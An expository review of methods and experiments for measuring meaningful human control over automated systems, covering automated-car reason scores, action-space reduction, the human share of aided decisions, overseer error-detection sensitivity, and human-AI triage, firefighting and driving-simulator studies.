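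Suryana simulated the manoeuvre with and without this supervision. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist, alternately braking and speeding up, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. By then, the driver's score had fallen to zero. With supervision, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores fell during the manoeuvre and then returned to 1.

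The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence that the car responds to reasons. The driver's score depends on the time spent close behind the cyclist and reaches 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds, so a car with a simple timer and permission to cross the line would have driven in much the same way.

The constants also have some odd effects. The policymaker's score falls below 0.7 only once the car is 1.78 metres over the line. A car driving down the middle of an oncoming lane 3.5 metres wide is 1.75 metres over, so it scores just above 0.7 and passes. The driver's impatience counts only within 12 metres of the cyclist. A car that stays 13 metres behind the cyclist all the way to the office therefore scores 1 for everybody, even though the passenger misses the meeting.

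All the functions use the same constant, 0.2, so being a metre too close lowers a score as much as following for a second too long. Suryana took the thresholds from studies of drivers and cyclists and treats the constants as adjustable. Kozlovski's objection to values in a unit that may not exist was partly unfair to the proximity scale, but it applies well to these functions. The shared cut-off of 0.7 also means that a low score for the driver's patience triggers a new plan just as a low score for the cyclist's safety does, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' ranking. Suryana leaves adding that ranking to the framework for future work.

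In a further version, the car scores several candidate paths on every reason before choosing one. It combines the scores for each person, then across people, and applies a balance function that discourages paths that neglect somebody. In simulations, the chosen path depended on whose reasons had priority, and there were trade-offs between safety and obeying the rules.

An invented example shows why balance matters. Staying behind scores 0.9 for the cyclist, 1.0 for the policymaker and 0.1 for the driver, an average of 0.67. Overtaking scores 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, an average of 0.65, so staying behind is slightly better on average. Subtracting half the gap between the highest and lowest scores lowers staying behind to 0.22 and overtaking to 0.60, so the car overtakes. With the same penalty, the car would also choose a path that scored 0.5 for all three people over staying behind, although that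 path is much worse for the cyclist, whom most of the experts put first.

### Narrowing other people's options

An overtaking car can leave a cyclist with nowhere to go. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), also from Delft, offers a way to measure this. An analyst counts the moves open to the cyclist given what the car did, and compares them with the moves that would have been open if the car had made a reference move, meaning the one that others would normally expect of it:

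reduction = (moves open after the reference move − moves open after the actual move) / moves open after the reference move

Suppose the cyclist could brake, keep going, speed up, swerve left or swerve right if the car stayed in its lane. If the car instead pulls alongside, the cyclist can no longer swerve left or speed up. The number of possible moves falls from five to three, a reduction of (5 − 3) / 5, or 0.4. If the car made a sixth move possible, the score would be −0.2. The full definition also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and limits results to between −1 and 1.

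The result depends heavily on the reference move. If local drivers always squeeze past cyclists and the analyst uses that as the reference, the same manoeuvre scores zero. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the moves. Splitting "brake" into gentle, firm and hard braking turns the five moves into seven and the three into five, so the reduction falls from 0.4 to 0.29, although nothing on the road has changed. All moves count equally, so the measure cannot show that the cyclist has lost the only comfortable one.

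The original study used a simulated grid on which agents moved simultaneously. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure to continuous movement, which is closer to real traffic. The paper uses the measure both to judge past events and to guide an agent's next move, so a car could in principle avoid paths that would leave a cyclist little room to move.

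The measure can also miss responsibility that several agents share. Suppose two cars both block the space to the cyclist's left. If either of them had made its reference move, the other would still have been in the way, so each car's reduction is zero and nobody seems to have caused the cyclist's predicament. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses such gaps by measuring the reduction that a group imposes together. (That paper misprints the function that limits the results. As written, it returns −1 for every input.)

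The formula applies even when no human is involved. When two driverless cars restrict each other's moves, it assigns causal responsibility to each car, regardless of who programmed them. An analyst could bring the measure closer to human control by counting the moves that an automated car leaves open to its own driver. A lane-keeping system that resists a deliberate swerve around a pothole would then score badly.

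### The human's share of a decision

Many automated systems recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a person. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of the decision is then the person's own. The measure uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result known in advance has an entropy of zero.

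Let X be the person's action and Y the machine's recommendation. The person's share is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, divided by the uncertainty about X beforehand:

share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines what the person does, because nothing remains uncertain, and 1 if the person's actions are unrelated to the recommendation.

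Take a machine that recommends yes and no equally often, and a person who follows either recommendation 90% of the time. The person also ends up choosing yes half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, which is 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47. Other rates of agreement give these shares:

| How often the person follows the recommendation | Share |
|---|---|
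| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

A person who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets the maximum share. If the person who follows 90% of recommendations starts rejecting another 10% at random, the share rises from 0.47 to 0.72 and the decisions probably get worse. The formula therefore measures the person's influence, not their competence. A person who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of zero, which is reasonable, since the machine still determines the outcome. But if a person says yes every time, whatever the machine recommends, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, even though the machine has no influence.

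Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies targets while an operator makes the final decision on every attack. They assume a rational operator who has some independent information, knows how good the machine is, and weighs mistakes the same way as the machine's designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%. If the machine is three times as good, the share is close to zero.

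On these assumptions, requiring a human in the loop guarantees that person very little influence. EU data protection law raises the same problem. It gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, but Douer and Meyer expect institutions to comply by adding people who rely largely on the system (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

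The model does not account for time. An operator who must approve each attack has the same share as one who can only abort it, because both have the same information. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the distinction between approving and aborting separates level 3 from level 4 and can decide whether a weapon is acceptable. An operator with one second to abort an attack has less control than the calculated share indicates. The model also assumes that the person and machine do not change over time, so an analyst should recalculate the share while operators are still learning.

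### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

In their first experiment, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play factory inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and a red or green light from a classification system, and decided whether to reject the item as defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. By varying the overlap, the researchers made half of the students weak judges, who could get about 69% right on their own, and the other half good judges, who could get about 87% right. Every student worked with both a weak system and a good one, which were also about 69% and 87% accurate.

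The computed share assumes that students make the best possible use of the light, while the measured share is based on what they actually did. For felt responsibility, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on themselves rather than the system.

| Student | System | Computed share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
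| Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Across the six conditions in this experiment and a second one, the correlation between computed and measured shares was 0.98. A high correlation shows that the two rise and fall together, but they can still be far apart. Weak students with the good system should have had a share of 12% but took 46%, because they overestimated their own ability. Taking the larger share made their decisions worse. Their performance was equivalent to getting about 84% right, when they could have got 87% by copying the light.

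In the second experiment, 30 students who were weak judges used a good system whose priorities differed from theirs. The system caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted a human share of 73%, and the students took 85%. With an equally capable system that shared their priorities, they took 43%. A manufacturer could therefore increase the human share by making the machine's advice less useful, which is not what people who demand meaningful human control want.

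Felt responsibility closely followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94, although it depended more on the students' opinion of the system than on their actual contribution. But the questions were about contribution, and people can feel that they contributed little and still accept that they must answer for the result. The students also answered a separate question about whether a person using the system remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.9 with the weak system and between 4.3 and 5.0 with the good one, so even on this question many students seem to have thought that better automation makes its user less responsible.

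These experiments support the model for simple, repeated decisions in which people learn at once whether they were right. They provide little evidence about a commander who faces one decision in a month. The share is also an average, so a crash investigator cannot use it to determine how much a driver contributed to a single crash. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds three measures for past events, one for repeated use of a system and two for a single interaction.

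### Whether overseers catch errors

Measuring whether a person's influence does any good requires knowing which of the machine's outputs were wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat checking those outputs as a signal detection task in which the errors are the signals. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from response bias (the overseer's general readiness to object).

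The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of errors the overseer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct outputs the overseer wrongly rejects. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

An overseer who catches 60% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate has a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Someone who objects at random has a sensitivity of zero, because the two rates are equal.

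The same formula gives 1.5 for an overseer who catches 90% of errors but has 40% false alarms. Suppose each of them checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Cautious about objecting (60%, 10%) | Quick to object (90%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 5 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | 380 |

A hospital whose system outputs tumour warnings may prefer the overseer who is quick to object, while a company that screens thousands of harmless messages may prefer the one who is slower to object. A regulator who set a pass mark only for sensitivity would not distinguish between them, so a sensible test would also report both rates.

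Sensitivity also distinguishes between people who have the same share in Douer and Meyer's model. Suppose a machine recommends yes and no equally often and is wrong 10% of the time on each. One overseer rejects every wrong recommendation and no others, while another rejects a random 10%. Both have a share of 0.47, but only the second has a sensitivity of zero.

The calculation is simple, but collecting the data is harder. A tester can plant known errors, as in the test for automation bias under Article 14, but their frequency affects how readily overseers should object. If missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct output, an overseer should object when the evidence favours an error by a factor of more than (1 − p) / p, where p is the proportion of outputs that are wrong. That factor is 4 if the tester makes 20% of the outputs wrong, and 99 if only 1% are wrong in normal work. Overseers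 who adjust correctly will therefore object far less readily at work than in the test, and will miss more errors. Their sensitivity should stay the same in theory, although boredom may well reduce it. Small tests are also a problem, because an overseer who catches all five planted errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The tester then has to correct the figure or plant more errors.

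Unfair outputs are harder to score than inaccurate ones because there may be no agreed correct answers. Langer and colleagues point out that the tester must therefore choose a standard of fairness first. If one tester requires equal rejection rates for men and women and another requires equal error rates, the same objection by an overseer can be a hit for one and a false alarm for the other. The sensitivity calculated from these scores can't be used to decide which standard is right.

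Some newer work takes the idea from theory towards measurement. Jakob (2026) notes in *Detecting Gender Discrimination* that researchers had mostly speculated about sensitivity and bias in judgements of discrimination, and takes a first step towards estimating both from data. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants in two online experiments checked information that AI had extracted. What they learned before the task and how the screen presented the information both affected how well they detected errors. This is useful to designers because an overseer's poor score may result from the screen design.

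*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains in more detail why overseers miss things. They have to notice a warning sign before they can judge it, and a badly designed interface, too little time, poor training or lapses of attention can keep them from noticing. Low sensitivity does not show which of these caused the misses. A tester could find out by changing one at a time, for example by giving the same overseers ten seconds per output and then thirty.

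### Which part of control each formula captures

| Measure | Part of control | Whose control |
|---|---|---|
| Reason scores | Fit between behaviour and people's reasons, which is part of tracking | Anyone for whom an engineer has written a function |
| Action-space reduction | Causal influence on how others can move | Any agent in the scene, human or machine |
| Human share | Causal influence on a decision | The person who makes the final choice |
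| Sensitivity | Ability to recognise errors | The overseer |

Reason scores come closest to measuring tracking, but a high score doesn't show that a system responds to the relevant human reasons, just as the snow-detecting classifier's perfect record didn't show that it had learned the right features. In Suryana's scheme, an unsupervised car on an empty road would score 1 for everyone. Even a supervised car would not change how it drives if the passenger's trip became urgent, because the published functions have no term for urgency.

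The human share has a different limitation, because it counts only the influence of the person who makes the final choice. Designers shape the machine's recommendations, and the formula counts their influence as the machine's. A share of zero therefore means that the operator has no influence, but the designers may still be in control.

None of the formulas covers tracing. Sensitivity comes closest, since an overseer who reliably catches a system's errors must have some understanding of where it goes wrong. But an overseer can be excellent at catching errors and still believe that the manufacturer is responsible for any they miss. Suryana compared drivers' behaviour in a simulator with their answers to a questionnaire, and also concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

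At the hospital with the chest X-ray software, testers could compute the radiologist's share of the decisions and her sensitivity to missed tumours. Neither figure would include the IT manager's decision to raise the software's threshold, which is where the chain of control broke. An assessor using the evaluation cascade could accept the radiologist's sensitivity as evidence for aspect C, her understanding of the system, but would still have to interview her and the IT manager for aspect D, their understanding of their moral responsibility.

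## Experiments with human-AI teams

A radiologist's sensitivity score and her interview answers are different kinds of evidence about human control. An experiment can collect both kinds while changing only the software's role in the same task. Researchers at TNO and Delft have run such experiments in simulated emergencies, where a person and a program share morally difficult decisions, such as who gets the last intensive care bed or whether to send firefighters into a burning building.

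### The first triage study

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at TNO proposed three signs that a human-agent team is under meaningful human control: the people in it feel in control, its decisions comply with ethical guidelines, and its decisions comply with those people's own moral values. Their study explored only the first.

Seven people with healthcare experience took part. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example for the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. In a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic, they sent patients to intensive care, to a ward or home. They worked alone first, then with software in three roles. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

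Participants felt most in control when the software only gave advice. Yet many of them saw advice that differed from their own opinion as a reason to change their decision, because they thought it reflected what doctors generally decide. One argued that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice came from ten non-experts who had sorted the same patients for the researchers. The participants' sense of control was therefore a poor guide to who was influencing their decisions.

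In the last round, the software made every decision itself, using moral preferences that the participant had stated beforehand. Elands and colleagues, also at TNO, count this "human-before-the-loop" arrangement as responsible use. None of the participants felt that stating their preferences had given them control. The interviews don't refute Elands and colleagues, since people can have control without feeling it. But the participants did not feel responsible for the software's decisions either, and four of them lost the motivation to supervise it, which would matter in a real hospital.

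### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), from the same group, turned the three signs into scores in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They ran their experiment in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds and have to choose between patients partly on non-medical grounds.

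The 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old and well educated, and none worked or studied in medicine. Each played a physician with three intensive care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Sixteen patients arrived in each round. Participants always did the first round alone, then tried three team designs in random order:

- Advice: the software shows statistics about earlier patients and recommends a decision, and the participant decides.
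- Shared: the participant and the software divide the patients between them.
- Autonomous: the software decides about every patient, following instructions it received beforehand.

After the first round, participants stated whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a bed. The software in the shared and autonomous designs used their answers. It gave each patient 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms and added a priority score between −1 and 1, the average of the patient's scores for fitness and the four social characteristics. If there were free beds, patients with a total of at least 3 points went to intensive care and those with at least 2 went to the ward. The rest went home.

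In the researchers' example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and healthcare workers. Two patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness. An unmarried male librarian of 28 gets 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points and goes home, while a married nurse of 62 gets 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 points and goes to the ward. The rule is crude, because a severely ill patient with even a slightly negative priority score gets fewer than 3 points and goes to the ward, even if all three intensive care beds are empty.

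Subjective control is how much control participants felt they had. After each round, they rated four statements on a scale of 1 to 5, about keeping an overview, time pressure, making appropriate decisions and distributing care well. They also saw four of the round's decisions, picked at random, and said how content they were with each.

Normative control is the proportion of decisions that comply with guidelines from an outside authority. The researchers simplified the official Dutch triage guidelines, and a medical expert judged in advance which of the three destinations would comply with them for each patient.

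Moral control measures how well the decisions match the participant's own stated values. If a participant prioritizes married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scores 1, to the ward 0, and home −1. The final score is the average over the round's 16 decisions.

### What differed between the designs

The table gives the main results for all four conditions, including the round without software. Chi-squared (χ²) values above about 7.8 are significant at the 5% level.

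| Measure | Result | Test | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | Similar in all conditions | χ² = 6.17 | No |
| Contentment with decisions | 3.1 on average, lowest in the autonomous design | χ² = 3.74 | No |
| Normative control | 54% of decisions on average | F = 18.79 | Yes |
| Moral control | Alone −0.02, advice 0.12, shared −0.22, autonomous −0.14 | F = 2.49 | No |
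| Surviving patients | Most in the advice and shared designs | F = 33.7 | Yes |
| Moral burden of the task | Lowest in the autonomous design | χ² = 9.44 | Yes |

Of the three components, only normative control clearly depended on the design. Compliance was highest when participants shared the patients with the software, and next highest when they received advice. It was lowest when they worked alone, but not significantly lower than with the autonomous design.

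Practice may explain part of this, because everyone worked alone first. Each condition also had its own set of 16 patients. The researchers made the sets similar, but one decision is worth about six percentage points, so a few harder cases in one set could affect the ranking.

Neither self-rated control nor contentment differed significantly between designs, although the paper's conclusion describes the subjective measures as sensitive enough to detect differences. Under the autonomous design, participants did feel less moral burden, like the task less and find it less believable. These findings are useful to designers, but they aren't ratings of control, since people can feel less burdened because something else has taken control.

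### Why the three components came apart

The three components did not change together. They may capture different parts of control, which would be a good reason to measure all three, and Van den Bosch and colleagues call them complementary. But the mismatch could also come from faulty measurement, since at least two of the measures have faults.

The autonomous design can be used to check the moral score, because its software applied the participant's stated values to every patient. The score should therefore have been clearly positive, but it was −0.14. If the score does not detect values that the researchers programmed into the software, it is unlikely to detect them in people's own decisions. Symptoms probably outweighed the values, since a preference about marital status could change a patient's total by only 0.2 points in either direction. The score also averages all 16 decisions, although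 participants were told to use their own values only where the guidelines gave no answer.

The standard deviation of 0.98 in the advice design also looks odd, because on a scale from −1 to 1 it would mean that nearly every participant scored close to one extreme or the other.

Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that their moral measure did not work and attribute this mostly to the questions. Simply asking people whether age should matter does not make them reflect deeply, so the researchers suggest using dialogues or more immersive scenes. These could produce better statements of people's values, but they would not fix the scoring.

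None of the four statements in the subjective measure mentions control, and one is about time pressure "when making my choices". A participant who watches the software make every choice has little reason to report such pressure, and so could get a good score. The researchers concede that people can believe care was well distributed without feeling that they controlled the distribution. The test of self-rated control also included only 19 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

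Normative control varied with the design, but it measures the team's results. Van den Bosch and colleagues call it a weak measure because a team can comply with the guidelines by coincidence. If the software followed them perfectly while the participant slept, normative control would be 100%. In the autonomous design, the score therefore mostly reflects the software's performance. The low score there may show only that this scoring rule was crude, and a better rule might reverse the ranking.

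### From a focus group to a firefighting experiment

Most experts in Verhagen and colleagues' 2024 focus group also doubted that a team's results are a reliable sign of human control. Two added that a single case can mislead, and one of them thought that enough cases would give a good overall picture.

The experts were more interested in why an operator failed to step in. All five thought that an operator who misses a moral decision because of overload lacks meaningful control, since the system demands more than a person can reasonably do. If the operator had not realised that a decision was morally sensitive, the experts wanted to know why. An inexperienced operator may need training, but one who had no way to find out should not be held responsible. The responsibility may then lie with the designer or nobody.

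Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) applied their firefighting version of the evaluation cascade in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts to supervise simulated robots that searched a burning building for victims. Each participant worked with two robots, for up to 15 minutes each. The robots made some decisions and handed others to the participant, who could take over any decision or return it to the robot.

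Each robot used an equation to decide what to hand over. Firefighters had chosen the features that mattered, and 54 survey respondents had rated the moral sensitivity of different situations from 0 to 6. The researchers then fitted one equation for each of four kinds of decision. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim, it was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the fire's source)

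With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim close to the source, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2 − 0.48 = 3.99. The less autonomous robot handed over every decision above 3.5, so the participant would make this one. The more autonomous robot handed over only decisions above 5, so it would make this one itself. In practice, participants received about 71% of decisions from the first robot and 19% from the second.

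The robots also explained why they kept a decision or handed it over. A third of the participants saw only basic information. Another third also saw how much each feature contributed to the sensitivity, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

### A control score made of five measures

The researchers converted five measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and, following the cascade, took the lowest as the participant's control score.

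| Measure | Source | How often it was the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Seven statements about felt control | 19% |
| Involvement | Eight quiz questions about the situation | 19% |
| Understanding of the robot | Eight quiz questions about the robot | 39% |
| Interaction with the robot | Proportion of correct choices to intervene or not | 10% |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two questions about who was responsible | 12% |

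The average control score was 0.51 with the less autonomous robot and 0.47 with the more autonomous one. The difference was statistically significant but small. The type of explanation had no significant effect on the score.

Participants who saw explanations of the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robots. With the more autonomous robot, this effect grew once the sensitivity passed about 4.1. The researchers interviewed 22 participants about their reasons, as the experts in the focus group would have wanted. Those who had left decisions to the robot mostly said they trusted it.

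The cascade's rule helps explain why this change in behaviour did not raise the control score. Intervening better raises the score only if intervening was the participant's weakest point, and it rarely was. The most common weak point was understanding of the robot, but the quiz included questions such as in which office the robot had found a mildly injured man. A supervisor can forget that and still know when the robot needs correcting. Understanding may have scored lowest because it had the hardest questions.

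Part of the less autonomous robot's advantage also came from the scoring. The researchers set 4.2 as the sensitivity above which a human should decide. The less autonomous robot already handed over every decision above 3.5, so a participant who never intervened got full marks for interaction. The more autonomous robot kept the decisions between 4.2 and 5, and participants had to take them back, which they did only 27% of the time on average. This is a weakness of the more autonomous design, because it depends on people noticing what the robot should have handed over. But full marks with the less autonomous robot don't show that participants were paying attention.

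The responsibility measure is even harder to interpret. It averages how responsible participants held themselves for bad outcomes and how responsible they held the robot. The paper does not mention reverse-scoring the answer about the robot. If the researchers did not reverse it, blaming the robot would raise a participant's score for understanding their own responsibility.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to greater robot autonomy. Participants agreed more often with the less autonomous robot's allocations and rated it slightly higher on moral trust. However, only 38 of the 72 noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over nearly four times the share of decisions that the other did. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other, and five had no preference. The number of people who missed the difference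 seems more worrying for human control than a score of 0.47, because supervisors who don't notice how much a machine is deciding are unlikely to correct it.

### Who decides what the right decision was

Measuring normative control in the triage experiment and interaction in the firefighting experiment both require an answer key. For triage, a single ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience supplied it, spending three hours judging 64 patient cards one at a time. The nurse knew the guidelines and that beds were scarce, but not how many were free when a participant had to decide.

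The guidelines assign a severely ill patient who is otherwise fit to intensive care, but a participant who expects sicker patients later might choose the ward to keep a bed free. That choice counts as a violation under the answer key even if it saves a life. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe participants used this strategy but acknowledge that their data cannot confirm it.

The answer key may also make a perfect score impossible. Suppose the nurse accepted only intensive care for seven of the 16 patients and no bed became free during the round. At least four of the seven would have to go elsewhere, so the best possible score would be 12 out of 16, or 75%. The average of 54% is therefore a poor measure of how well participants did, and only the differences between designs mean much.

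In Van den Bosch and colleagues' approach, an outside authority sets the norms and an expert in the field interprets them. They suggest improving the procedure by having several experts judge each decision in its full context. This is sensible, but the experts may disagree. If two nurses agree about only 70% of the patients, a participant can lose marks for a decision that one of the nurses would also have made. Researchers should report how far the experts agree alongside any score for normative control. They could also have the experts complete the same rounds, with the same beds, and check whether participants' decisions fall within the range of the experts' decisions.

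The firefighting experiment used people's comfort to set the standard for when a human should decide. Survey respondents rated how comfortable they would be if a robot made each decision, and the fitted line crossed from comfort to discomfort at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for this standard. They expect that another threshold would have changed little, since they used this one only to score participants' interaction with the robots. But the finding that people took back only 27% of the decisions they should have also depends on the threshold. Comfort is also a questionable standard, because people can be comfortable with a machine that decides badly.

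The triage experiment measures moral control against each participant's own values. A participant who thinks old people should have lower priority would score well by sending them home. This fits the philosophical account, in which a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. The two scores can also conflict. The triage guidelines gave priority to younger patients, so a participant who favoured older ones could not always satisfy both the guidelines and their own values.

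### Lay people and simulated deaths

Simulations let researchers compare designs under nearly equal conditions. No hospital could send the same patients through three kinds of triage to see which worked best. If a design makes people stop supervising, researchers can find this out in a simulation before anyone gets hurt.

It is hard to say whether professionals would behave like the participants. The 21 people in the triage experiment learned the task from a video of about seven minutes and printed guidelines, so advice may help them far more than it would help a doctor. In the firefighting experiment, 68 of the 72 participants were under 35, and the researchers acknowledge that a more diverse sample would make the results more general. The seven healthcare workers in the earlier study provide a partial check. They also disliked the autonomous design, but they deferred to advice from amateurs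 despite their own experience.

The participants' decisions also had no real consequences. Some participants in the triage experiment described their choices as oppressive, so the simulation did affect them emotionally to some extent. But in a real emergency unit, doctors might feel much more relief at letting software decide, or fear of blame might make them check everything. The experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

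*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) brings the firefighting studies together and moves closer to practice by using a physical robot. Firefighters normally steer such robots remotely by camera, which is difficult in smoke. The new system proposes a destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The dissertation also criticises the wider field for its weak connection to real applications, citing a review in which most simulated test environments had been used in only one or two studies.

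A ranking of designs may depend on the simulation that produced it, which would make the ranking less reliable. Verhagen recommends shared test environments in which researchers can replace one component, such as the robot's behaviour, and keep the rest unchanged. Another team could then check whether the less autonomous robot still ranks higher when the quiz is easier or the participants are firefighters.

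## A driving simulator experiment on steering and felt control

People in the firefighting experiments controlled a robot through occasional decisions, but a driver steers continuously, and a simulator can record the forces on the steering wheel 50 times a second. If such recordings showed how much control a driver has, testers would not need quizzes or interviews. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by George, Suryana and colleagues at Delft, reports the most direct test so far of whether behaviour reveals meaningful human control in driving.

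### Two ways to share a steering wheel

The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road. Their car kept to 50 km/h and had to overtake nine vehicles travelling at 40 km/h by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming cars. Participants had no pedals and could only steer. Each completed one manual trial and eight automated ones, all lasting about 100 seconds.

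In the automated trials, a motor turned the wheel to follow a recorded path. The researchers compared two ways for the driver and the motor to share the wheel, with four trials of each in random order. Under haptic shared control, both apply force at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and push against it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The motor gives way when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, roughly the effect of hanging a 100-gram weight from the rim. It gradually takes over again once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for a second. Both versions were deliberately basic and gave no warnings.

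Every automated trial included a fault that came without warning. At some point the car's recorded path crossed a motorcyclist's, as if the sensors had missed him, and the car would hit him unless the driver steered away. The researchers varied which motorcyclist was involved and where he appeared. They had told participants that the system was still in development and that they must intervene when it behaved unsafely.

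Participants therefore encountered eight faults in about 14 minutes of driving and had good reason to stay alert, unlike a commuter whose car has driven without a fault for months.

### From properties to questionnaire items

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under meaningful human control:

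| Property | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Compatible representations | Whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood its behaviour, and whether they and the car were working towards the same goal |
| Ability and authority to control | Whether they had sufficient control |
| A link to a responsible person | Whether they felt responsible for the driving task |

The other two statements were about safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the property of an explicit moral operating domain because it concerns the automation's design, which was identical in both modes. Leaving it out makes sense when comparing two ways of steering, but a regulator assessing a real car would need to include it.

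One statement can cover only part of a property. For example, feeling responsible for the driving task could mean having the job of driving, having caused the outcome, or being the person to blame. The researchers kept the list short because participants had to go through it eight times, and they describe the items as examples, not a full measure. The items also measure only what participants felt, not whether they could have steered the car out of trouble.

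### What the simulator recorded

The researchers chose eight behavioural measures and predicted how each would differ between the modes.

| Measure | Definition | Prediction for shared control | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Time from the start of the car's swerve towards the motorcyclist to the driver's first detectable response | Shorter | Yes |
| Steering conflict | The driver's torque multiplied by the motor's, positive when they push in opposite directions | Lower | No |
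| Maximum torque | The driver's strongest push on the wheel | Lower | Yes |
| Steering reversals | Changes of steering direction larger than 1°, per second | Fewer | No |
| Jerk | How abruptly the car's acceleration changes | Lower | No |
| Time to collision | How close in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist | Longer | Yes |
| Takeovers | How often the driver began to override or oppose the motor | More | Yes |
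| Path deviation | Typical distance between the car and the recorded path | Larger | No |

They also recorded how long the car spent in the opposite lane, but made no predictions about it.

Steering conflict matters most for the results. If the driver pushes left with 1.5 newton metres and the motor pushes right with 0.8, the conflict is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A driver pushing with 3.0 against a motor pushing with 0.4 also gets 1.2, so the number doesn't show which one is pushing harder.

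Four of the eight predictions held at the usual 5% level. An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Suryana's dissertation, used a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006, to allow for the number of tests. Only three predictions met that threshold, because the p-value for time to collision was 0.03.

Of those three measures, reaction time and the number of takeovers are hard to interpret because the researchers defined them differently for each mode. Under shared control, the reaction time ended when the driver and the motor began to push against each other, but under traded control it ended when the motor's authority had fallen below a set level, which happens slightly after the push that causes it. Some of the extra reaction time under traded control may therefore come from the definition. One long correction can also count as several takeovers under shared control if the driver's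 grip wavers, because the motor keeps pushing, whereas under traded control the motor has already given way. Maximum torque has the same definition in both modes, and it suggests that drivers used less force under shared control.

Participants also seemed to prefer shared control. In the dissertation's analysis, they rated their control about one point higher under shared control than under traded control, and their understanding of the car and sense of working together about 0.8 points higher. Their ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly. The researchers made no predictions about these ratings and treat the differences as something to investigate in later experiments.

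### One link out of fifteen

The main question was whether the recordings could stand in for the ratings. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and what participants felt:

| Rating | Behaviour predicted to go with a higher rating | Links that held |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Faster reactions, less torque, fewer reversals, less jerk, longer time to collision | None |
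| The car understood me | Less conflict, fewer takeovers | Less conflict |
| I understood the car | Less conflict, fewer reversals | None |
| Working together | Less conflict, less torque, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | None |
| Responsible | More takeovers, larger path deviation | None |

The more the driver and the motor steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The slope is probably in rating points per standard deviation of conflict, which would make the effect about a third of a point on a ten-point scale for each standard deviation.

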